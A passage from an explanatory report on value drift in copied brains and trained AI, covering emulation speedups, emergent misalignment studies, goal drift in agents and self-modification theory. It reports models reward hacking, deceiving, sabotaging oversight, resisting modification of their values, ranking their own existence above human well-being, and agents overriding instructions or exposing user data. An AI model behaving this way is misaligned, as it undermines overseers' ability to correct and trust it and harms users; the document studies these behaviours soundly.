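An unmodified copy has only the teacher's abilities. Engineers could try to make it smarter, but nobody has a theory of which features of her brain carry her values, so their changes may alter the copy's values along with its intelligence. By the time the copy was clever enough to work out how to protect its values, they might no longer be the ones it started with, and it would then protect the new ones.

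The dilemma shows that nobody could promise the teacher's values would survive, but it doesn't show that they probably wouldn't. People can learn calculus and still love their children, and some changes to a copy might be just as harmless, though others are more worrying. The 2026 memo argues that making someone much smarter is a far larger intervention than the small biochemical changes that can alter personality. It also argues that the effects would be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI whose design engineers control.

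Engineers could try a change on one copy and discard that copy if the result seemed wrong, which no embryo clinic can do with a child. This protects well against damage that shows quickly, but poorly against slow change unless the engineers run the altered copy for years before relying on it.

How much drift is acceptable also depends on the alternative. A copy that kept most of the teacher's concern for other people might be a poor successor to her but still a much better choice than an AI that had never shared any of it.

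### A thousand years in a year

Engineers can run the teacher's copied brain faster without changing anything else about it, so speeding it up seems to avoid the problem of not knowing what carries her values. At 1,000 times human speed, her copy would live 1,000 subjective years in a calendar year and could finish a career's work in two weeks.

The copy would also go through 1,000 years of ordinary human change. The corrected correlation of 0.925 over seven years, from the personality studies of adults between 50 and 70, gives a rough idea of how much. If every further seven years weakened the link by the same proportion, the correlation after *T* years would be:

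*r(T)* = 0.925^(*T*/7)

| Subjective years | Correlation with the original's traits | Calendar time at 1,000 times human speed | Calendar time at 5 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.93 | 2.6 days | 1.4 years |
| 70 | 0.46 | 26 days | 14 years |
| 200 | 0.11 | 73 days | 40 years |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 1 year | 200 years |

On these assumptions, after a calendar year at the higher speed, the copy's personality would resemble the teacher's no more than a stranger's does. Real correlations might level off above zero, because the copy keeps the same basic brain design. Personality is also only a rough guide to values. A stranger's mind is still within the human range, but nobody has lived even 150 years, so there is no evidence that a mind stays within that range for 1,000.

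The copy's surroundings would also be strange. If an ordinary friend took a minute to answer her question, she would wait nearly 17 hours. She would need other fast copies for company, and they would form their own society with little influence from ours. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, says that someone could drive a copy insane by running it 10,000 times faster than everything else, but predicts that any competent scheme would avoid that.

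In the comments under that essay, one reader doubted that he still shared the values he had held ten years earlier, and expected a fast copy to diverge from him quickly. The essay's author replied that people usually endorse the way their values change. The reader guessed that only about 10% of this apparent agreement reflected anything the past self would have said. Nobody can check this with a person, but a copy's operators could restart the version saved on its first day, describe what its later self had come to care about, and ask whether it approved. If it did, the change wouldn't count as drift. But the test depends on an accurate description, and the later self might be the one who writes it.

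Such high speeds may also be unattainable. The 2026 memo estimates that one copy would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, costing about $40,000 an hour, and could reach at most about five times human speed. The chips must exchange results 10,000 times for every simulated second, and at ten times human speed their calculations alone would take too long. Different hardware could change these figures.

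For many tasks, operators could run more copies instead of running one copy faster. A hundred copies working for one subjective year do as much as one copy working for a century, and each has only a year in which to change. This doesn't help with work that one mind must do in sequence, such as developing a theory in which each idea depends on the last.

### Choosing among copies of one person

Operators could prevent even that year of change by replacing the copies often. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Carl Shulman, 2010) describes an operator who saves the state of a copy when it is rested and at its best. For each short task, the operator starts a fresh copy from that state, lets it finish the task and deletes it. Any number of copies can work this way, all with the values of the saved state, because none runs long enough for its values to change. Deleting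 a copy also erases its experience, so for tasks that require learning, the operator has to save a new state after the learning, and that state may have slightly different values.

The method works best with people who don't mind deletion. Shulman thinks that some people wouldn't mind, because they care that someone just like them continues, or because they value a cause more than their own survival. In a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. Employers would have good reason to copy people who don't mind deletion, so the population of copies could have unusual values before any of them had drifted.

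The same tools could also change values quickly. Shulman imagines operators who teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, or alter their software to imitate the effects of drugs and surgery. The operators then use the best performers as templates for the next round and delete the rest. This is selective breeding that starts from a single person, and each round might take a week.

Suppose that operators make 1,000 altered copies in each round and keep the most productive. Suppose also that the copies vary only a tenth as much as people do, and that their productivity has a correlation of 0.1 with callousness.

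1. The best of 1,000 copies is typically about 3.2 SDs above their average in productivity, as measured by the spread among the copies.
2. That copy is on average 0.1 × 3.2 = 0.32 of those SDs more callous, or 0.032 SD on the scale of differences between people.
3. After 100 weekly rounds, the increase is 3.2 SDs on the human scale, if each round produces as much new variation as the last and the effects add up.

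In just under two years, a person of average callousness would have become more callous than about 99.9% of people, though no single week's change would have been noticeable. The operators might never have tested for callousness, but if they did, they could select against it just as quickly. Shulman suggests psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software, and concludes that people should choose and cultivate benevolent early copies.

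Carl Shulman expects competition to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The economist Robin Hanson, who later wrote *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of copied brains, is unconvinced. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that keeping values identical across a large group has significant drawbacks. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A firm that always went back to a single saved state would therefore innovate less. He adds that evolution and culture have long shaped people to be loyal to their teams, so increasing loyalty further would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

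Hanson thinks that contracts, property and trade would provide most of the cooperation Shulman wants. For example, a copy could agree before its creation to end its life when it can no longer pay for its computer time. Hanson admits that this would select for minds that accept such terms peacefully, but he thinks the selection would be far weaker than a superorganism would need. His objections are persuasive against a single group of copies running a whole civilisation, but weaker against selection within one firm, because he too expects the workers in a given range of jobs to be copies of one intensively trained person. Whoever trains that person can therefore shift the values of the entire workforce.

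### Imitating a person without copying the brain

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes a way to build something like an emulation without a scan. Developers would train an AI to predict what one particular person will do, using recordings from that person's brain. At first, the recordings would be made so soon before each choice that the AI could almost read the choice off them. The developers would then use earlier and earlier recordings, so that the AI had to work out the choice itself. They would train the AI from scratch rather than adapt a large existing model, so that it probably wouldn't start out much smarter than the person.

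Such a system is a trained AI by origin, and the proposal depends on whether training would make it work internally as the person does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how a simpler imitation would fail. A language model trained on someone's diary could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't. The diary contains too little information to determine the writer's brain.

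Brain recordings contain much more information, but another difficulty remains, which the essay takes from Yudkowsky. An actress who can predict everything you might do has to be cleverer than you, so a very good predictor might be a different and more capable mind that is only playing the part. The essay accepts this argument but replies that the problem goes away if the recordings almost determine the person's next action, because predicting it is then no harder than running a copy. That answer is reasonable in principle, but it requires far better recordings than anyone can make now.

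The author also concedes that the copy would drift from the original unless someone took steps to prevent it, and that it would have to keep studying the original to stay faithful. The author expects even an imperfect copy to care at least a little about the person it came from, and to protect them. An affectionate person's copy very likely would, though the copy of someone who disliked themselves might have less reason to.

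A reader of the essay raised a more basic objection, that a perfect imitation of a dangerous person would be dangerous. The reader had met a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and some of the reader's ancestors were sincere believers who wanted communities where the government punished disagreement. An AI faithful to any of them could be a catastrophe. The author answered that developers should copy more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent majority could restrain the rest, as it does now.

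As with enhanced people, that majority is only a partial safeguard. It works while the copies are roughly equal in number, speed and ability, but copies that outnumbered the police or thought much faster than them could escape restraint.

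## How trained AI systems acquire and change values

Unlike a copied brain, which starts with one person's values, a trained AI must get all its values from training. Before training, a language model is a network of billions of numbers set at random, and it produces gibberish. Training usually has three stages.

### What each stage of training adds

In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in a vast body of human text. For each token, it incurs a loss:

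loss = −ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a story reads "she held the dying man's hand", and the network gives "hand" a probability of 0.05. The loss on that token is about 3.0. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7.

Predicting text well requires knowing a lot about people. A network trained on enough hospital dramas can continue the lines of a devoted nurse or of one who poisons her patients, and pre-training rewards both equally. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the likely origins of a model's worst behaviour and found recurring stories about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026).

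Developers then choose a character, typically a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and train the network on replies that fit it. The network can still write many other characters, including the poisoner, but it now responds to users as the assistant by default.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A score is a single number, so it carries much less information than an example of a good reply. It can also reward bad behaviour that the grader fails to notice. For example, a model trained to write programs that pass certain tests may learn to cheat on the tests, which researchers call reward hacking.

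Later training stages can weaken the effects of earlier ones because they all adjust the same network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined models that had learned reward hacking on real coding tasks, where the grader scored only code. The models deceived more and were more likely to sabotage oversight, though they hadn't become broadly malicious.

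### Knowing human values and having them

Millidge expects trained AIs to start fairly close to human values. He argues that people get their most admired values mainly from culture, through language, which would mean that a language model learns from the same source. He says models already understand contemporary morality well and can apply it to somewhat new situations. He adds that a network trained to imitate examples can't learn the opposite of the lesson, as a resentful pupil can, though he grants that reinforcement learning might allow it.

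Yudkowsky and Soares reply that knowing human values is different from having them. A con man may know what a widow cares about better than her friends do and use that knowledge to rob her. Both sides can therefore agree that models understand morality and still disagree about what a powerful model would do.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training doesn't determine what a mind will want once conditions change. They compare this to the human taste for sweetness, which helped our ancestors find energy-rich food. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. An AI trained to serve people might likewise invent something that satisfies the aim it acquired in training better than serving people does.

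The human taste for sweetness didn't drift when sucralose arrived. It had never been a desire for energy, but satisfying it also supplied energy until someone made a sweetener without the calories. If the analogy holds, an AI's values could be far from ours from the start and stay stable, and nobody would notice the difference until the AI had new options.

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that selection and training will change our human descendants too, so this argument would imply that they will also want alien things and kill anyone weaker. He suspects that an AI's past training is some guide to what it will want later. He also doubts that all influence over an AI must come early, because people may have a long time to react to its behaviour and reward what they like.

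Readers of a reposted copy of the review argued about how predictable such surprises are. Falk Lieder thought the taste for sucralose was predictable, because evolution gives animals simple detectors for useful things, and a good enough imitation will trigger them. Engineers could look for similar weaknesses in an AI. Erich Grunewald answered that this reasoning works for ice cream but not for poetry, monasticism or the peacock's tail. One might be able to predict that training will go wrong somewhere, but not how.

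The philosopher Maarten Boudry compares AI development to dog breeding. Breeders select against aggression, and most dogs are friendly. This comparison is a good reply to the claim that selection always produces selfish creatures. But breeders can watch how a dog behaves in the kind of home where it will live, while AI developers can't yet watch how a model behaves in a world where it is more powerful than they are.

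Millidge can also point out that nobody knows how human values would extend to such a world. That weakens the case for preferring enhanced humans, but it doesn't make AI safer. The models' good grasp of morality shows only that they have learned human values, so the useful experiments test whether that learning governs their behavior.

### Stated preferences and actual effort

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models' preferences were consistent, because an AI whose choices contradicted one another would hardly have values at all. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer. The pairs came from a set of 500 outcomes, including receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

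They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average *μ* and a variance *σ*². The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²) )

Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's answers, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

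Larger models were more decisive and more coherent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning the model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Some models had preferences no developer would have wanted, such as valuing their own existence above human well-being. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had already emerged in AI.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment, in which models only stated their preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences also motivate models. They first repeated the questions with seven newer models and again found coherent answers. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor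 would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. They could also do worse, since work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

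A preference that has no effect on effort is a weak candidate for a value. But testing for an effect on effort could miss real values. A conscientious translator may work equally hard whichever charity receives her fee, and still care which one does. Models did poorer work for harmful causes, which suggests that something from training affects their effort, though Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid.

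Models' choices are better evidence of their preferences than what they say they prefer. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain outcomes, and found that these described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. Opinion surveys have the same weakness as stated preferences. In the simulated societies based on the World Values Survey, models also misrepresented the spread of human opinion from the start.

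### Narrow training with broad effects

An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, first reported in 2025, gave evidence that training can change a model's conduct. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on about 6,000 coding requests paired with replies that contained security flaws but didn't mention them. Afterwards, in conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and recommended violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

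It is also a plausible case of value drift during training. The original GPT-4o did not choose the change, and would almost certainly condemn the new conduct if someone described it.

The effect doesn't depend on code. Wang and colleagues produced it in GPT-4o with bad advice on subjects including health, law, careers and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers in Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, from zero to 40.7%.

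Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers in a single field. Its misconduct spread to other fields, although it had received only scores and had no bad examples to imitate. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training. Safety training made no such difference when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad examples. The assistant character may therefore give some protection against bad rewards, but little against bad examples.

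Most of these studies use a handful of questions and report one overall rate of bad answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, from sycophancy to help with weapons. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the problem, and left out test items from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated:

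shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible rate. If a model deceived in 50% of cases before training and 70% after, the shift is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

| Model | Average shift over eight behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
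| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Bigger models weren't consistently safer. Control models trained on the same prompts but with good replies hardly changed, so the bad replies rather than the extra training caused the shifts.

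Two models with the same overall rate of misconduct could misbehave quite differently. Among pairs with identical rates on the eight questions most studies use, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. On average, the models trained on insecure code scored zero on those questions but had become more discriminatory.

The deception test compares each answer with a reference answer, so it may mark a model as deceptive when the model has only forgotten facts. Ministral-3-14B lost enough ability for this to explain part of its high score. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once and used other language models as judges.

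These experiments measure behaviour. The main reason to suspect that values have also changed is that the misconduct spreads widely, and one new aim could explain both the flawed code and the praise for tyrants.

### Villains inside the network

Wang and colleagues examined the inner workings of GPT-4o to find what its different kinds of misconduct had in common. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break these activations into about 2.1 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable themes. They then looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning.

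Ten of the features strongly controlled misbehavior. One, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them behave better. Some reasoning models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy".

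A simpler method, persona vectors, comes from Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025). Researchers run a model once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be kind, and subtract one set of activations from the other:

persona vector = average activations when evil − average activations when kind

Researchers can measure how far additional training moves a model in a particular direction. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning could cause broad shifts of this kind.

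Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Bad fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. On this account, fine-tuning brings back characters from pre-training that the assistant had displaced, so it doesn't have to teach the model to behave badly.

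Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model turns into a villain. They took a model before its bad training and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data, as the model represented them:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and the average for the training prompts

After training, models gave more evil answers to nearer prompts. The correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to act evil did not show this pattern.

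Li and colleagues also rewrote the training data in a different format while keeping its content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code and insecure code into advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They then found the direction that insecure-code training had produced in one model's activations, and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. This made the second model worse, although it should have helped if both models had adopted the same villainous persona.

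This is good evidence against a complete change of character, although the language model's scores for the answers correlated only moderately with a human's (about 0.6). It doesn't rule out persona features, because a model might take on a bad character only in situations that resemble its bad training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before the narrow training, even those of the model that had only been pre-trained, partly predicted which answers would later go wrong. Pre-training therefore seems to affect where later damage appears.

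### Repairs that leave something behind

Good training might also reverse the effects of bad training. Wang and colleagues reported that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Many developers would find that reassuring, since such a small dataset takes few resources to produce.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models then did well on the usual questions, but some still gave misaligned answers when asked to format their reply as Python code, which made the conversation look like the bad training data.

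Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from models trained on a mixture of insecure code and good conversations.

| Model and share of insecure code | Ordinary questions | Same questions, answer formatted as code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
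| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, 8.7% of GPT-4o's answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to a user bored on a road trip.

Developers can also add a note to the training data that permits the bad behaviour, a method called inoculation prompting. The model then learns that it is only following instructions, and usually behaves well elsewhere. Anthropic has used this method in training its own models. Dubiński and colleagues found that the note, or a harmless note of similar form, could trigger misconduct later. Using training examples that included reasoning or came from the model itself reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

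The experiments were small and artificial, and all these repairs reduced misconduct. But a few bad examples may also slip into real training data among many good ones.

A former gambler who relapses only inside betting shops still has considered choices, because he can regret the relapse after he leaves. It is less clear what would count as a considered choice for a model that is kind in some contexts and cruel in others, and such a model may not have a single set of values.

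### Drift during a conversation or task

A model's conduct can also change over a long conversation, although nothing in the network changes. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in four models from 2024. Each managed an imaginary investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Emails and news stories then pressed it towards the other aim. The researchers compared its investments with those it made without pressure:

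drift = share invested in line with the goal without pressure − share invested in line with it under pressure

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2.

All four models drifted in at least some conditions. When the instruction to maximise profit was brief, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. An emphatic instruction greatly reduced the drift.

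The researchers also told the models to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal almost perfectly even after 64. When models failed, they usually stopped buying the wrong shares but didn't sell the ones they already held.

Long stretches of meaningless filler produced little drift, so the length of the conversation probably wasn't the main cause. Drift rose when the filler took the form of the model's own earlier replies. The models seem to have been continuing a pattern, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

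*Inherited Goal Drift* shows that newer models resist direct pressure much better than older ones, but some still have trouble switching goals when their instructions change. The researchers had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Some apparent drift came from misunderstanding the goal; GPT-5-mini's disappeared when the researchers stated it more clearly.

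These studies test whether a model keeps to an instruction, and a model that loses track of its task hasn't changed its values. But there is some evidence that models hold on to values that come from training. Arike and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, who found that Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to keep its values from being modified, although no prompt had told it to.

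Much newer models have shown a clearer attachment to values learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a series of 12 tasks and an instruction to favour one value over another, such as speed over security, while comments in the code supported the opposite. GPT-5 mini at first obeyed the instruction to favour speed, but by the ninth task it broke that instruction in every run. It largely obeyed when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

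In a study by Saebo and colleagues, an agent moved away from its instructions and towards what its training had taught it to favour. They call this drift, but in the sense used in this report it looks more like value stability. Claude Haiku 4.5 did much the same when privacy or security conflicted with usefulness or convenience. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, exposed users' personal data when comments argued that this would be useful.

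This is some of the best evidence here that training gives models something like values, because the agents acted on them against instructions. It isn't conclusive, since comments about security may be more persuasive than comments about speed. The experiment also didn't test whether the agents would resist retraining. An attachment to good values can also be exploited, for example by someone who leaves a false security warning in the code to make an agent ignore its owner.

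Agents can fail more dramatically on very long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. This looks like a breakdown rather than a new aim. Agents on long tasks also compress their earlier work into summaries, and they can no longer follow an instruction that a summary leaves out.

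### Change from one version to the next

Developers may produce a new version of a model by training the old one further or by training a new one from scratch on different data. Either way, the new version's values can differ from the old one's.

Some differences between versions are improvements. Gemma-4-31B shifted much less under bad training than either Gemma 3 model did, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly shifted. But the Gemma models also differ in size, and the Qwen3.8-27B result may be misleading because the model has an unusual design and Domingues and colleagues' fine-tuning method left much of the network untouched.

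AI systems have also begun to shape their own successors. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), researchers gave a short statement of values to agents that rewrite their own code. Agents told to value openness performed significantly differently from agents told to value conservation, and some values led to larger and more complicated programs on all six tasks. Later rounds built on that code, so a design choice prompted by the statement could persist even if the statement were later removed. This is a change in design rather than in what the agent cares about, but it shows one way an early value could affect a whole lineage.

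If a developer tests a new version of a model and finds that it doesn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority, that finding describes the model's behaviour but doesn't establish what it values. A model may exceed its authority because it has an aim of its own, or because it interprets its task too broadly. To show drift between versions, the developer would have to run the same tests on the previous version and find that it stayed within its limits.

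## Minds that can rewrite themselves

In most of the cases so far, a mind's values changed because of what other people did to it or what it lived through. A mind that could edit its own design or build its own successor could also change its values directly, but many theorists expect it would try to keep them as they are.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, gave an early and influential argument for expecting almost all sufficiently advanced AIs to protect their goals, along with whatever they use to measure their success. An agent that plans ahead chooses the future that best serves its present goals. If it lost those goals, it would stop working towards them, which would usually make them less likely to be achieved. The agent will therefore resist a change to its goals much as it would resist losing its tools or its money.

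Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes a similar argument and calls the aim "goal-content integrity". He is wary of Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Most people have no urge to fill out a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want.

Yudkowsky's example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Suppose Gandhi's utility, a measure of how good an outcome is by his values, falls by 1 for each person he kills. He expects to kill ten people if he takes the pill, and his changed self's utility would rise by 1 for each.

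| | Utility by Gandhi's present values | Utility by the values the pill would give him |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the pill | 0 | 0 |
| Take the pill | −10 | +10 |

The present Gandhi makes the choice, so he uses the first column and refuses the pill. He may know that he would be delighted afterwards, but that doesn't count in the pill's favour.

Gandhi should still take the pill if the benefit is large enough, though. If someone offered to save 15 other lives in return, and he valued each at +1, taking it would score −10 + 15 = +5. (A Gandhi who refused to kill on principle wouldn't make this calculation.) Omohundro also allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their goals. For example, a peaceful mind whose rivals could read its goals might give itself a desire for revenge to deter them from attacking.

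Many people also hope that their values will improve as they learn more. A mind with that hope would protect its ways of reflecting and learning, and might be horrified by an offer to make its present opinions permanent.

### Three kinds of agent

Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent judges the future by its present goals and foresees what a rewrite would do. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when either assumption fails. In their model, the agent chooses two things at every step: an action in the world, and the goals it will have at the next step. Each step has a utility *u* between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less:

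value = *u*₁ + *γu*₂ + *γ*²*u*₃ + …

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a perfect score at every step adds up to 10.

Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the goals it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores every step by its present goals, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, however it rewrites itself.
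- A realistic agent scores every step by its present goals and predicts how its rewritten self would act.

Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that it earns an average reward of 0.5 per step when it plays properly and would earn 0.1 per step once it stopped caring about chess.

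| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of setting its utility to 1 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally. A hedonistic agent can do no better than set its utility to the maximum. It may then take any actions, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep that score. An ignorant agent may ruin itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. If a realistic agent starts with the best plan for its original goals, every later version will serve those goals equally well. It can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster.

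In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard had proved the weaker result that an agent will not change its goals if it changes itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, because they see no gain in changing their goals. If agents could change themselves without a definite gain, an ignorant agent might change its goals, while a realistic agent would still make only harmless changes.

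The hedonistic chess player's values haven't drifted under the definition used here, because it chose the change. A hedonistic Gandhi would likewise choose to take the pill. A mind can therefore lose all its original values without value drift if it never objected to losing them.

The proof for realistic agents depends on strong assumptions. The agent knows which of its actions will change it and how, and its rewrites don't affect what it observes of the world. The model also leaves out other people who might change the agent's goals. The proof doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to report wins that never happened. A realistic agent meant to learn its goals gradually from people would want to stop learning and keep its current guess.

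Everitt and colleagues admit that it is nearly a tautology to say realistic agents do well when judged by their original goals. The results about the other two kinds of agent are more informative, because they show that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent protect its goals. Everitt and colleagues also warn that AIs designed to maximise reward at each step, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to change their goals.

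People seem to be a mixture of realistic and hedonistic agents. A mother who refuses a drug that would make her happy to neglect her children is reasoning like a realistic agent. But people also come to prefer whatever they can get, which psychologists call adaptive preference formation. A man who deliberately learned to enjoy a job he couldn't leave would be closer to a hedonistic agent.

### Trusting a successor

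An agent that builds a smarter successor has to judge whether the successor will keep the agent's goals. It can't predict everything the successor will do, because a successor that predictable wouldn't be smarter than the agent. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that take an action only when they can prove it is safe. They called the problem "tiling", because each agent should pass its important properties on to the next, the way a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor.

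The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from the 1950s. Suppose that a formal system, such as standard arithmetic, can prove the sentence "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true". The theorem says that the system can then prove *P* itself. In symbols, where ⊢ means "proves" and □*P* means "the system proves *P*":

if *T* ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then *T* ⊢ *P*

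If a system could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. A consistent system can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove that everything it proves is true.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a toy version. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. It is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. The program can look up whether any given statement is provable in arithmetic.

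An obvious design is a program *X* that says yes to chocolate and accepts a successor only if arithmetic proves that the successor is a winner. If arithmetic proves only truths, *X* is a winner. But it would reject an exact copy of itself:

1. To accept the copy, *X* needs a proof that *X* is a winner.
2. *X* accepts every provable winner, so this proof would have to establish that every provable winner really is a winner.
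3. That includes a program *N* that always refuses chocolate. Arithmetic would therefore prove "if *N* is provably a winner, then *N* is a winner".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic would then prove that *N* is a winner. This is false, and arithmetic can also prove that it is false, so if arithmetic is consistent, the proof that *X* needs doesn't exist.

An AI that requires proof of safety has the same trouble approving a successor that shares its logic. It can approve a successor that relies on a weaker logic, because a stronger logic can prove a weaker one sound. But each generation would then have to use a weaker logic than the last, and eventually no generation could approve a successor.

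The toy program could avoid all this by accepting only exact copies of itself. Every copy would then be a winner, but the program would never improve.

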